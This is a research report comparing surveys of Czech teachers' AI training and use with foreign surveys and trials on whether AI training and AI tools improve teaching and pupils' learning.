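About half a year after the release of ChatGPT, researchers at Palacký University in Olomouc and the education division of Microsoft's Czech branch surveyed 2,175 teachers. The university's *České školy a umělá inteligence* (2023) reports that 13% had attended training on using AI tools at school and that 33% actively used AI for their school work.

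The researchers emailed their online questionnaire to all basic and secondary schools in three rounds, addressing both heads and individual teachers. They collected answers from 25 April to 30 June. They also spread the link through the education ministry's website and through teachers' groups, including one for the teaching of computing, but some teachers' organisations refused to pass the link on. About 86% of the respondents taught at basic schools.

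Unlike the NPI, the university didn't depend on heads to forward the questionnaire. But its 39 questions were mostly about AI, so teachers with no interest in it had little reason to answer. The share of all teachers with training was probably even lower than 13%.

Attendance must have risen very quickly after that. By September 2024, about 57% of the teachers in the NPI's survey had been to AI training, 44 points more than about 15 months earlier. The two surveys had different respondents, so the 44 points are approximate, but no plausible difference between the samples could explain a gap that large. Attendance probably rose only another 9 to 12 points by September 2025. That small rise puzzled the NPI, but it came after most of the growth.

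*Česká škola & umělá inteligence*, Univerzita Palackého v Olomouci's slides from the same 2023 survey, shows that 22.5% of teachers agreed that their head supported the active use of AI at the school, 26.8% disagreed and 50.6% did neither. Many of this last group had probably never heard their head mention AI. About 24% of teachers felt ready to use AI in their teaching, and about 52% didn't. The written report gives the second figure as 54.6%, apparently by mistake, since the answers on the slides add up to 51.6%.

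### School rules in 2023

Seven in ten teachers said their school didn't regulate the use of AI, and 9.7% said it had rules in its internal regulations. The rest presumably didn't know. The 70% is a share of teachers, several of whom may have worked at the same school, although Univerzita Palackého v Olomouci describes it as a share of schools.

Teachers often set limits of their own. Two thirds never forbade pupils to use AI, 30% regulated it according to the situation, such as differently in lessons and for homework, and 3% banned it. Three times as many teachers regulated AI themselves as worked at a school with written rules. In 2025, 61% of leaders told the NPI that they left the matter to teachers, an arrangement that already existed in practice two years earlier.

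Schools' rules had become more common by then, but it is hard to tell by how much. In the NPI's survey, 23% of leaders from basic schools and gymnasia said in autumn 2023 that their school allowed AI under set conditions, more than twice the 9.7% of teachers who had reported written rules a few months earlier. Some schools may have introduced rules over the summer. More likely, heads counted conditions that they had only announced at a staff meeting, or that some teachers hadn't noticed. The NPI's own figures rose by only about a third, to roughly 31% of leaders reporting conditions in 2025. Comparing that 31% with the teachers' 9.7% would make it look as if rules had tripled.

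Cheating was already one clear reason to want rules. About 34% of the teachers knew that their own pupils had used AI to cheat, most often to write an essay, report or other homework.

### What counts as using AI

Small changes in wording produced very different results even within the university's survey. When teachers were asked whether they used generative AI in their private life, in preparing lessons or in teaching, 28% chose preparation and 16% chose teaching. They were then asked what they used ChatGPT or Bing Chat for in teaching and given a list of activities. This time 62% said they didn't use them, so up to 38% apparently did. The list included planning lessons and writing tests, which many people would call preparation. Seeing the list may also have reminded teachers of things they had tried once.

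The university also defined AI very broadly. Its list of tools included voice assistants, and it deliberately didn't distinguish between AI, machine learning and neural networks. About 53% of teachers said they used at least one AI tool privately or for work. The researchers noted that some of the other 47% might be using AI without realising it.

The university's survey found more AI use than the NPI's did several months later, in the autumn. In the NPI's 2023 survey, 17% of teachers at basic schools and gymnasia prepared lessons with AI and 9% used it in class, against 28% and 16% in the university's. Use was growing, so the difference must come from the samples or the questions. People who use AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, while the NPI's was mainly about the revised curriculum. The same bias could affect any survey that a technology company supports and that asks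 only about AI.

The electronics company Samsung and its partner EDU-AI surveyed teachers about their use of AI. In a short news item, *Teachers embrace AI but worry about accuracy and rules*, Pohanka reports that 62% of respondents used AI regularly or daily to create teaching materials, tests and presentations. Pohanka doesn't give the sample size or dates, or explain how the organisers found the teachers. Samsung sells devices to schools, which is a reason to want these details before relying on the number.

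Samsung's 62% is close to the roughly 65% of teachers who told the NPI in 2025 that they prepared lessons with AI at least once a month, but much higher than the quarter or so who described their use as regular. Either the Samsung respondents were keener on AI, or "regularly" included people who used a chatbot only every few weeks. Without the questionnaire, the match with the 65% is poor evidence that either figure is right.

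Pohanka also writes that teachers worried about AI's factual errors and about fair assessment of pupils' work, and wanted clearer guidelines. These complaints are more believable than the 62%, because Samsung had little to gain from them and because they match the NPI's findings on marking and school rules.

### The public's view

Czech adults are more worried about AI in education than the teachers who use it in class, but most adults want schools to teach children to work with it. The polling agency NMS surveyed about a thousand people online in late August and early September 2026, using a sample meant to represent the adult population. *Polovina Čechů se bojí, že umělá inteligence sníží kvalitu vzdělávání*, a November 2026 newsletter article from Respekt, reports that nearly half expected AI to harm the quality of education and 30% expected it to help. Asked whether schools should teach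 pupils to work with AI, 61% answered "definitely" or "rather" yes.

These views are compatible, since someone who thinks that chatbots will make pupils lazy may still want teachers to show pupils how to use them sensibly. The question also didn't specify an age, so a person who said yes may have had sixteen-year-olds in mind, while most teachers in the NPI's survey would start by grade 5.

The gap between the public and teachers is partly due to the wording of the questions. NMS asked people what effect they expected, while the NPI asked teachers who regularly used AI in class what effect they had seen. Only 7% of those teachers thought quality had suffered, but teachers who believed AI harmed their lessons would probably have stopped using it. The shares with a favourable view were much closer, at 30% of the public and a quarter of the teachers.

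Only 13% of adults thought AI should take over marking tests from teachers. Most teachers presumably agree, since more than two thirds of those who set homework never use AI to correct it.

Age made a modest difference. Support for teaching AI was highest among millennials, at 67%, while 36% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, would leave AI out of lessons. Lucie Režná of NMS suggested to Respekt that young people may feel they can learn about AI on their own, or that they may have been influenced by schools where AI has a bad reputation or is banned. The second explanation fits the other evidence poorly. Only two schools told the NPI in 2025 that they banned AI, and 3% of teachers did so in 2023. Many in Generation Z had also left school before ChatGPT appeared.

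Teachers don't seem to be far ahead of the public in using AI. In a poll by CVVM, the public opinion research centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Sociology, 51% of respondents used AI tools at least once a week and 27% never did. In the NPI's 2025 survey, about 19% of teachers didn't use generative AI. The comparison is rough because CVVM asked about AI tools of any kind and the public includes retired people.

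### The sources side by side

| Source | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univerzita Palackého v Olomouci | April to June 2023 | 2,175 teachers, volunteers | Attended training on AI tools at school | 13% |
| NPI survey | August and September 2025 | 4,997 teachers, volunteers reached through heads | Attended training on AI in teaching | 69% |
| Univerzita Palackého v Olomouci | April to June 2023 | As above | School has AI in its internal regulations | 9.7% yes, 70% no |
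| NPI survey | August and September 2025 | Leaders, one per school | School allows AI under set conditions | about 31% |
| Univerzita Palackého v Olomouci | April to June 2023 | As above | Uses generative AI to prepare lessons | 28% |
| NPI survey | August and September 2025 | Teachers, as above | Prepares lessons with AI at least monthly | about 65% |
| Pohanka | Not stated | Teachers, number not stated | Creates materials with AI regularly or daily | 62% |
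| NPI ČR | May to July 2025 | 27 people at eight basic schools | No set question on AI | Most or all staff trained in AI at two schools |
| Respekt | August and September 2026 | About 1,000 adults | Schools should teach pupils to work with AI | 61% |

The sources agree most on the direction of change. Far more teachers had trained in AI by 2025 than in 2023, and far more used it to prepare lessons. These changes are too large to be explained by differences in question wording. School rules on AI spread much more slowly, and teachers in both the NPI's and Samsung's surveys asked for clearer ones.

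The levels are less certain, because every teacher survey in the table either relied on volunteers or had no description of its sample. The surveys may agree partly because the same kind of teacher answered each time. The results on use also depend heavily on whether the question is about trying AI, using it monthly or using it "regularly". Training is easier to compare because a teacher has either attended a session or not, although none of the surveys measured how long the sessions lasted.

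No other source in the table counted the schools that had supported their teachers on AI, so the 91% figure can't be checked directly. The closest evidence is teachers' attendance at training, which suggests that support had become common by 2025 but doesn't show whether the share of schools was 91% or, say, 80%.

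## Foreign evidence on whether AI training for teachers works

The Czech survey counts the schools that gave support and the teachers who attended training. It does not show whether the training improved anyone's teaching, because the NPI had no similar group of untrained teachers to compare with the trained ones. Researchers in other countries have made such comparisons, but mostly to test AI tools rather than training. Pollsters abroad have also asked how common training and guidance are.

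### Training and guidance in the United States

In the winter of 2025/26, 58% of American teachers surveyed by the EdWeek Research Center for the newspaper Education Week said they had received some training on using generative AI in the classroom. The share had been 50% in autumn 2025 and just over 40% in October 2024 (Heubeck, 2026, *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*).

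The centre also asked how much training teachers had received, which the NPI apparently didn't. In autumn 2025, 14% of teachers reported several sessions and 5% ongoing training. By winter these shares were 22% and 9%. The share with less training, presumably a single session, fell from 31% to 27%. The share with repeated training therefore rose by 12 points within a few months, while the share with any training rose by 8. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, but they show the pattern the NPI suspected in Czech schools, of trained teachers returning for more training.

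Heubeck reports no ratings of the training from the teachers who took it, despite the question in the title. In February and March 2026 the centre asked 651 teachers how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, and 13% answered "not at all" and 24% "slightly". Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, an organisation that trains teachers, told Heubeck that many schools stop at the basics of saving time and never cover how to teach with AI.

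Formal guidance is scarcer than training. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 2,069 teachers by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, also from February and March. In it, 82% of teachers had received no formal guidance on applying AI to their work; 48% had received only informal guidance and 34% had received none at all. Guidance was rarer for particular tasks, with 58% having received none on marking and feedback and 69% none on using AI in one-to-one teaching.

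A third American poll, by the broadcaster NPR and the polling company Ipsos, asked 545 teachers what their schools offered. About four in ten said their school offered training related to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*. About half said their school had given no guidance on AI or that they weren't sure what the guidance was. Among teachers whose schools provided AI software, 35% knew of a formal policy on how teachers should use it.

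### Strategies in England

In June 2026, Hale reported in *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies* that only 2% of English schools had a formal AI strategy. A search did not find the study behind this figure, so it is unclear who answered, how many schools they represented and what counted as a "formal" strategy.

An earlier British survey suggests that the definition matters a lot. *Artificial advantage* (2025), a report by the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, found that 9% of state schools and 27% of private schools had a clear school-wide strategy for how staff use AI. The two studies most likely used different definitions, because otherwise more than three quarters of the state schools with a strategy would have had to abandon it within about a year.

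According to the same report, 21% of state-school teachers had received formal training in AI and 45% had received informal training. Among private-school teachers, the shares were 45% and 77%.

### Why the countries can't be ranked

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPI survey, 2025 | Czech school leaders | Any support the school gave | 91% |
| NPI survey, 2025 | Czech teachers | Any training in using AI for teaching | 69% |
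| Langreo | US teachers | Any guidance, formal or informal | 66% |
| Heubeck | US teachers | Any training on generative AI in the classroom | 58% |
| Michigan Public | US teachers | School offers AI training | about 40% |
| Sutton Trust | Teachers at British state schools | Formal AI training | 21% |
| Langreo | US teachers | Formal guidance on using AI at work | 18% |
| NPI survey, 2025 | Czech school leaders | Worked-out AI strategy | about 10% |
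| Hale | Not known | Formal AI strategy | 2% |

The four American figures range from 18% to 66%, although they all describe the same country at about the same time. Comparing the Czech 91% with the American 18% therefore does not show that Czech schools are five times as supportive. More teachers said they had been trained than said their school offered training. Some had probably trained elsewhere, and others may have been thinking of a session their school no longer runs.

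The closest American figure to the Czech 91% for "some support" is the 66% with any guidance, formal or informal. But the American figure comes from teachers and the Czech one from heads, which alone makes a large difference. In the NPI's own survey, 82% of leaders said their school had arranged training, but only half of teachers said they had attended training organised by their school. Subtracting the same 32 points from the Czech figure gives 59%, which is below the American one. This adjustment is crude, since people can receive a guide without attending anything, but it shows that the Czech lead is weak evidence of better support.

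Training is the fairest comparison because teachers answered the surveys in both countries. In autumn 2025, 69% of the teachers surveyed in Czechia and 50% in the United States reported AI training. The gap may be partly real, but it may also come from the samples, because the Czech teachers volunteered for the survey.

Czechia looks no better than other countries on written strategies. A country can therefore rank near the top or the bottom depending on whether pollsters ask about help for teachers, training attendance or written strategies.

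### What teachers learn from a course

Training can succeed in one respect and fail in another. The education researcher Thomas Guskey recommends checking how participants react, what they learn, whether their school supports the change, whether they use what they learned and whether their pupils benefit. The *Comparative European Evaluation Report* (Paris, Labetoulle and colleagues, 2024) applied this scheme to AI4T ("Artificial Intelligence for and by Teachers"), the largest trial found for this report that tested an AI course for teachers.

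Education ministries in France, Italy, Slovenia, Ireland and Luxembourg recruited 1,003 volunteer teachers, most of whom taught mathematics or languages to pupils aged 15 to 17. In every country except Luxembourg, the evaluators randomly assigned half the schools to get the course in the 2022/23 school year and the other half to wait until the evaluation was over. The course had an online part on how AI works, its uses in education, and law and ethics, plus webinars or in-person meetings. It took 14.5 hours over three months in France and 17 hours over two months in Luxembourg. Slovenian teachers spent almost 25 hours on it, including time for the evaluators' questionnaires.

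The course had a significant effect on what teachers knew about AI, but little effect on whether they used it and generally none on their opinion of it, according to Cnesco's *AI4T, a pioneering project for AI in education* (2024), a presentation by the French centre that led the evaluation. Teachers were very satisfied with the course, but they asked for more practical content and said they had limited access to AI tools. In a France Education International leaflet on the project, one participant called it a very good first course and wanted a second that would guide teachers through trying something in class.

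The Italian results give an idea of the size of the gain. *Fostering AI literacy in education* (Niewint-Gori, Storai and Mori, 2026) compared 60 teachers who had taken the course with 50 who hadn't yet.

| Outcome | Scale | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI techniques | 1 to 5 | 3.31 | 2.27 |
| Telling AI tools from other software | 1 to 6 | 5.41 | 4.47 |
| General knowledge of AI | 1 to 6 | 5.23 | 4.70 |

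Niewint-Gori and colleagues don't report these differences in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for comparing trials. This unit shows how large an effect is relative to how widely people's scores vary. Calculating from their significance tests gives a rise of roughly 1 SD in familiarity and about 0.75 SD in general knowledge, which are very large effects for any kind of training.

There are good reasons to discount these results. Teachers rated their own familiarity, and those who have just finished a course on machine learning will naturally rate themselves as familiar with it. The analysis also left out 165 of the 275 Italian teachers who had filled in the first questionnaire, because none of their pupils had returned one. Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if people drop out of both for similar reasons, and nobody can check that here. The results on how easy teachers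 found AI to use are especially hard to interpret. The article's summary lists ease of use among the improvements, but according to the results section, trained teachers found AI harder to use because they had a more realistic idea of it.

Trained Italian teachers also felt less anxious about AI and enjoyed it more, but Cnesco found that training generally had no effect on perceptions across the five countries. Cnesco's result deserves more weight because the Italian analysis used a small and unusual part of the sample.

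AI4T is also dated. Its teachers took the course when ChatGPT was a few months old and few of them used AI. Four in five Czech teachers now use AI, so a small effect on use matters less than it did. A trial today would have to measure whether trained teachers use AI better than untrained ones, which is much harder. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) points out that the questionnaires and knowledge tests in common use don't measure what teachers do in their work, or what happens to the pupils and colleagues who use what they make. The paper draws on more than 17,000 messages to chatbots that educators built during a course. As its title indicates, people used the chatbots differently from how the educators had tested them.

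Two newer trials, both registered in advance by researchers at Yale, Monash and Curtin universities, may help show whether training works. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* describes a trial of an eight-week course for primary and secondary teachers, due to run from March to June 2026. It would test the effect of the whole course and, separately, of lessons on how to supervise AI. *Gen AI Platform for Teachers* (2026) concerns both access to AI tools and training in them, and was due to end in June 2026. No results from either trial have been found.

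### Time saved on preparation

The best evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from a trial in England for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that tests teaching methods. The EEF's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?* reports that 259 teachers took part. All taught science to pupils aged about 11 to 13. At 34 secondary schools, 129 teachers got ChatGPT and a guide to using it for lesson preparation. The teachers at another 34 schools agreed not to use generative AI for planning.

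The trial lasted ten weeks, and the evaluators compared preparation time in weeks 6 to 10, after the teachers using ChatGPT had had time to get used to it. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that these teachers spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons and the others 81.5, a saving of about 25 minutes, or 31%. To check quality, the researchers had a panel of science teachers rank samples of lesson materials. The panel didn't know the purpose of the project, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, and its rankings showed no sign that quality had suffered.

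The result, which the EEF published in 2024, is still the most encouraging one for schools that can offer only a written guide. In the Czech survey, 43% of schools offered a guide, among other things. But the trial can't separate the guide's effect from ChatGPT's, because the teachers who got the guide also got ChatGPT, and the others had neither. That would have required a third group with ChatGPT and no guide. Most Czech teachers would belong in that third group today, since they already use AI, with or without training.

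Twenty-five minutes is also less than 1% of a 50-hour week, so it's unsurprising that many teachers don't notice their week is shorter. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload but only a third said it had cut their hours. One in ten said their workload had grown. Perhaps teachers spend the time they save on other parts of the job.

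### Teaching practice and pupils' learning

A trial in Turkey casts doubt on whether teachers can save time with AI without making lessons worse. In spring 2025 a private school chain gave some of its teachers a chatbot adapted to the national curriculum, while the others carried on as usual. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth assigned the teachers to the two groups at random and followed their pupils, as they report in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. The experiment lasted ten weeks and included 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. It took place in fourteen schools, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*.

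Pupils whose teachers had the chatbot found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group to about the 46th percentile. Average results in external exams didn't change, but results fell among pupils of teachers whose classes had been doing worse before the experiment. These pupils also lost confidence.

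Nobody had told the pupils that their teachers were using AI, so dislike of AI can't easily explain the drop. The teachers mainly had the chatbot write lecture notes, exercises and exams, and they changed little of what it produced. Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat such material as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't watch lessons or study the materials.

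The trial tested access to a tool, not training, so it is not evidence that training fails. If anything, it supports training, and the FutureEd article draws the same lesson, calling for training programmes, safeguards and better software. The trial also did not compare teaching with AI to teaching without it, because teachers in the other group could use any AI they liked. The effect is small and comes from one tool in one chain of private schools. Still, the teachers used the tool for preparation, which is also what Czech teachers use AI for most. A workshop that taught Czech teachers only to produce worksheets faster could make the problem worse.

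Other trials have had better results when AI did a narrower job. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University summarised the trials below, among others.

| Country | Participants | What the AI did | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 874 teachers | Summarised reports on pupils' assignments | Standard reports | 8 weeks | Pupils finished more assignments, but scores didn't significantly improve |
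| United States | 369 maths and science teachers | Gave feedback on the questions they asked in class | No feedback | 5 months | 20% more questions that probed pupils' thinking, but no clear effect on pupils' reasoning |
| United States | 900 tutors, 1,800 pupils | Suggested what to say during maths tutoring | No suggestions | 2 months | Pupils' mastery of topics up by 4 to 14 percentage points |
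| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Guided pairs of pupils in half of their maths lessons | Usual lessons | 8 weeks | Maths scores up by 0.26 SD |

In the second and third trials, the AI acted somewhat like a coach, commenting on teaching or suggesting the next step. Inexperienced and lower-rated tutors benefited most in the tutoring trial, the opposite of the result in Turkey. One difference is that the tutors got a specific suggestion when they needed it, whereas the Turkish teachers had to judge a finished worksheet. But using AI to train teachers is different from training them to use AI. *Artificial intelligence enabled professional learning*, from England's National Institute of Teaching, rates the evidence on AI-based training as weak and its effects on teachers as mixed.

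The trial in Sierra Leone found the largest effect on pupils. Teachers guided how pupils used the AI by setting the objectives, giving them prompts to work with and leading class discussions. Because the trial compared the whole package with ordinary lessons, it can't show how much of the effect was due to the teachers. Google, which makes the AI, was one of the organisations behind the study.

### Reviews of the research

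On 10 November 2026, Walker and colleagues published an updated review, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). ("K-12" means American schooling up to age 18.) Their collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 could credibly test cause and effect. Of these, 42 were about tools for students and 12 were about tools for educators, with two counted in both groups.

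None of the 12 studies compares teachers trained in AI with teachers who weren't. The English trial comes closest, because its teachers had a guide. The review doesn't include AI4T, perhaps because the collection draws mainly on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Even so, an extensive search for rigorous studies found none that tested whether training teachers in AI makes a difference, which is what matters most to a school planning a workshop.

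The review is more useful on what a workshop should teach. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when it explains material or guides their practice than when it does the work for them. In a trial with about 1,000 Turkish secondary pupils, those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance largely avoided this drop. In another trial, 211 American undergraduates used either AI or traditional resources to learn about an unfamiliar topic. The AI group knew more, both straight away and a week later. Their gains lasted better if they had mainly asked for explanations than if they had the AI draft their essay.

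This last comparison is weaker than it looks because the students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Explanations don't reliably help either. When 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 practised maths online, adding an AI tutor with hints and explanations slowed them down and didn't improve their overall learning on a later test. The review's cautious conclusion is that neither kind of use helps consistently.

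The economist David Deming reads much the same literature more hopefully. Of the 75 studies covered in *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), 49 had broadly positive results, 16 were mixed or found no effect, and 10 were negative. To check whether researchers had been hiding bad results, Deming looked at 14 studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. This is only partly reassuring, because 14 studies is a small sample and a registered study whose authors never released the results would be missing from both groups.

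Counting positive studies also reveals little about any one use of AI, because it gives a laboratory exercise with 50 adults the same weight as a year in real classrooms. Deming and the Stanford team give similar practical advice. Deming thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for students who do their own thinking first, but that letting it think and write for them is harmful.

Schools have reason to be more suspicious of favourable summaries of research on AI in education. An audit of 39 meta-analyses, papers that pool the results of many studies, found that all 39 reported benefits and that they had serious flaws which peer reviewers had missed (Barshay, 2026, *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*). *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) also describes these papers as deeply flawed. Individual trials have found gains, losses and no effect, so unanimous favourable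 results would be odd even without an audit. In England, a £2.5 million research fund opened in June 2026 to fill what its organisers call an "urgent evidence gap", including on whether pupils now leave their thinking to AI (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*).

### What makes teacher training effective

Research on teacher training in general may be the best guide, since there is so little evidence on AI training. Niewint-Gori and colleagues cite a 2009 article by Laura Desimone, an American education researcher, for the view that lasting change takes support well beyond the first course. Desimone's article became the standard account of good training. In it, she argues that training should deal with the content of a subject, let teachers practise, fit what their school expects of them and bring colleagues together. It should also last at least 20 hours,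 spread over about a semester.

Limited evidence suggests that longer training works better. In a 2007 review for the US education department, Kwang Suk Yoon and colleagues found that only nine of more than 1,300 studies were sufficiently rigorous. Programmes of more than 14 hours improved pupils' results, while the three shortest, of 5 to 14 hours, had no significant effect.

The evidence for coaching is stronger. A coach watches a teacher's lessons or discusses them in detail, gives feedback and returns to see what changed. In 2018, Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan pooled 60 studies of coaching and found that it improved teaching by about 0.5 SD and pupils' test results by 0.18 SD. The effects were smaller in large programmes, probably because it is hard to find enough good coaches.

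Some researchers doubt that the standard list of features identifies what matters. Sam Sims and Harry Fletcher-Wood argued in 2021 that finding a feature in many successful programmes proves little unless it is rarer in unsuccessful ones, which earlier reviews had seldom checked. One counterexample is a large American trial of training in early reading, which Michael Garet and colleagues reported in 2008. Teachers had several days of subject-based training, and some also had a coach. They learned more about teaching reading and changed some of their teaching, but their pupils' scores didn't rise, and the coaching made no significant difference.

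AI4T looks similar. The training lasted about as long as Desimone recommends, and participating teachers knew more afterwards but barely changed what they did. Czech schools mostly offer less. Workshops are far more common there than individual consultations, and even in the NPI's project, participants averaged only about nine and a half hours of training.

A workshop for the whole staff brings colleagues together, but it can hardly cover the content of a subject when it includes maths, Czech and PE teachers. Consultations, which 26% of schools offered, are the closest thing to coaching on the Czech survey's list. But a consultation could just as well be half an hour of help with logging in to Copilot, so probably far fewer schools offered real coaching on AI.

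How much this matters depends on what a school wants from the training. A short session and a written guide may well be enough to teach staff not to type pupils' names into a chatbot. The English teachers saved time with little more than a guide. Better teaching probably takes practice in a teacher's own subject and feedback from someone who has seen the lessons. Such support is expensive, and Czech school leaders showed less demand for individual mentoring than for group sessions.
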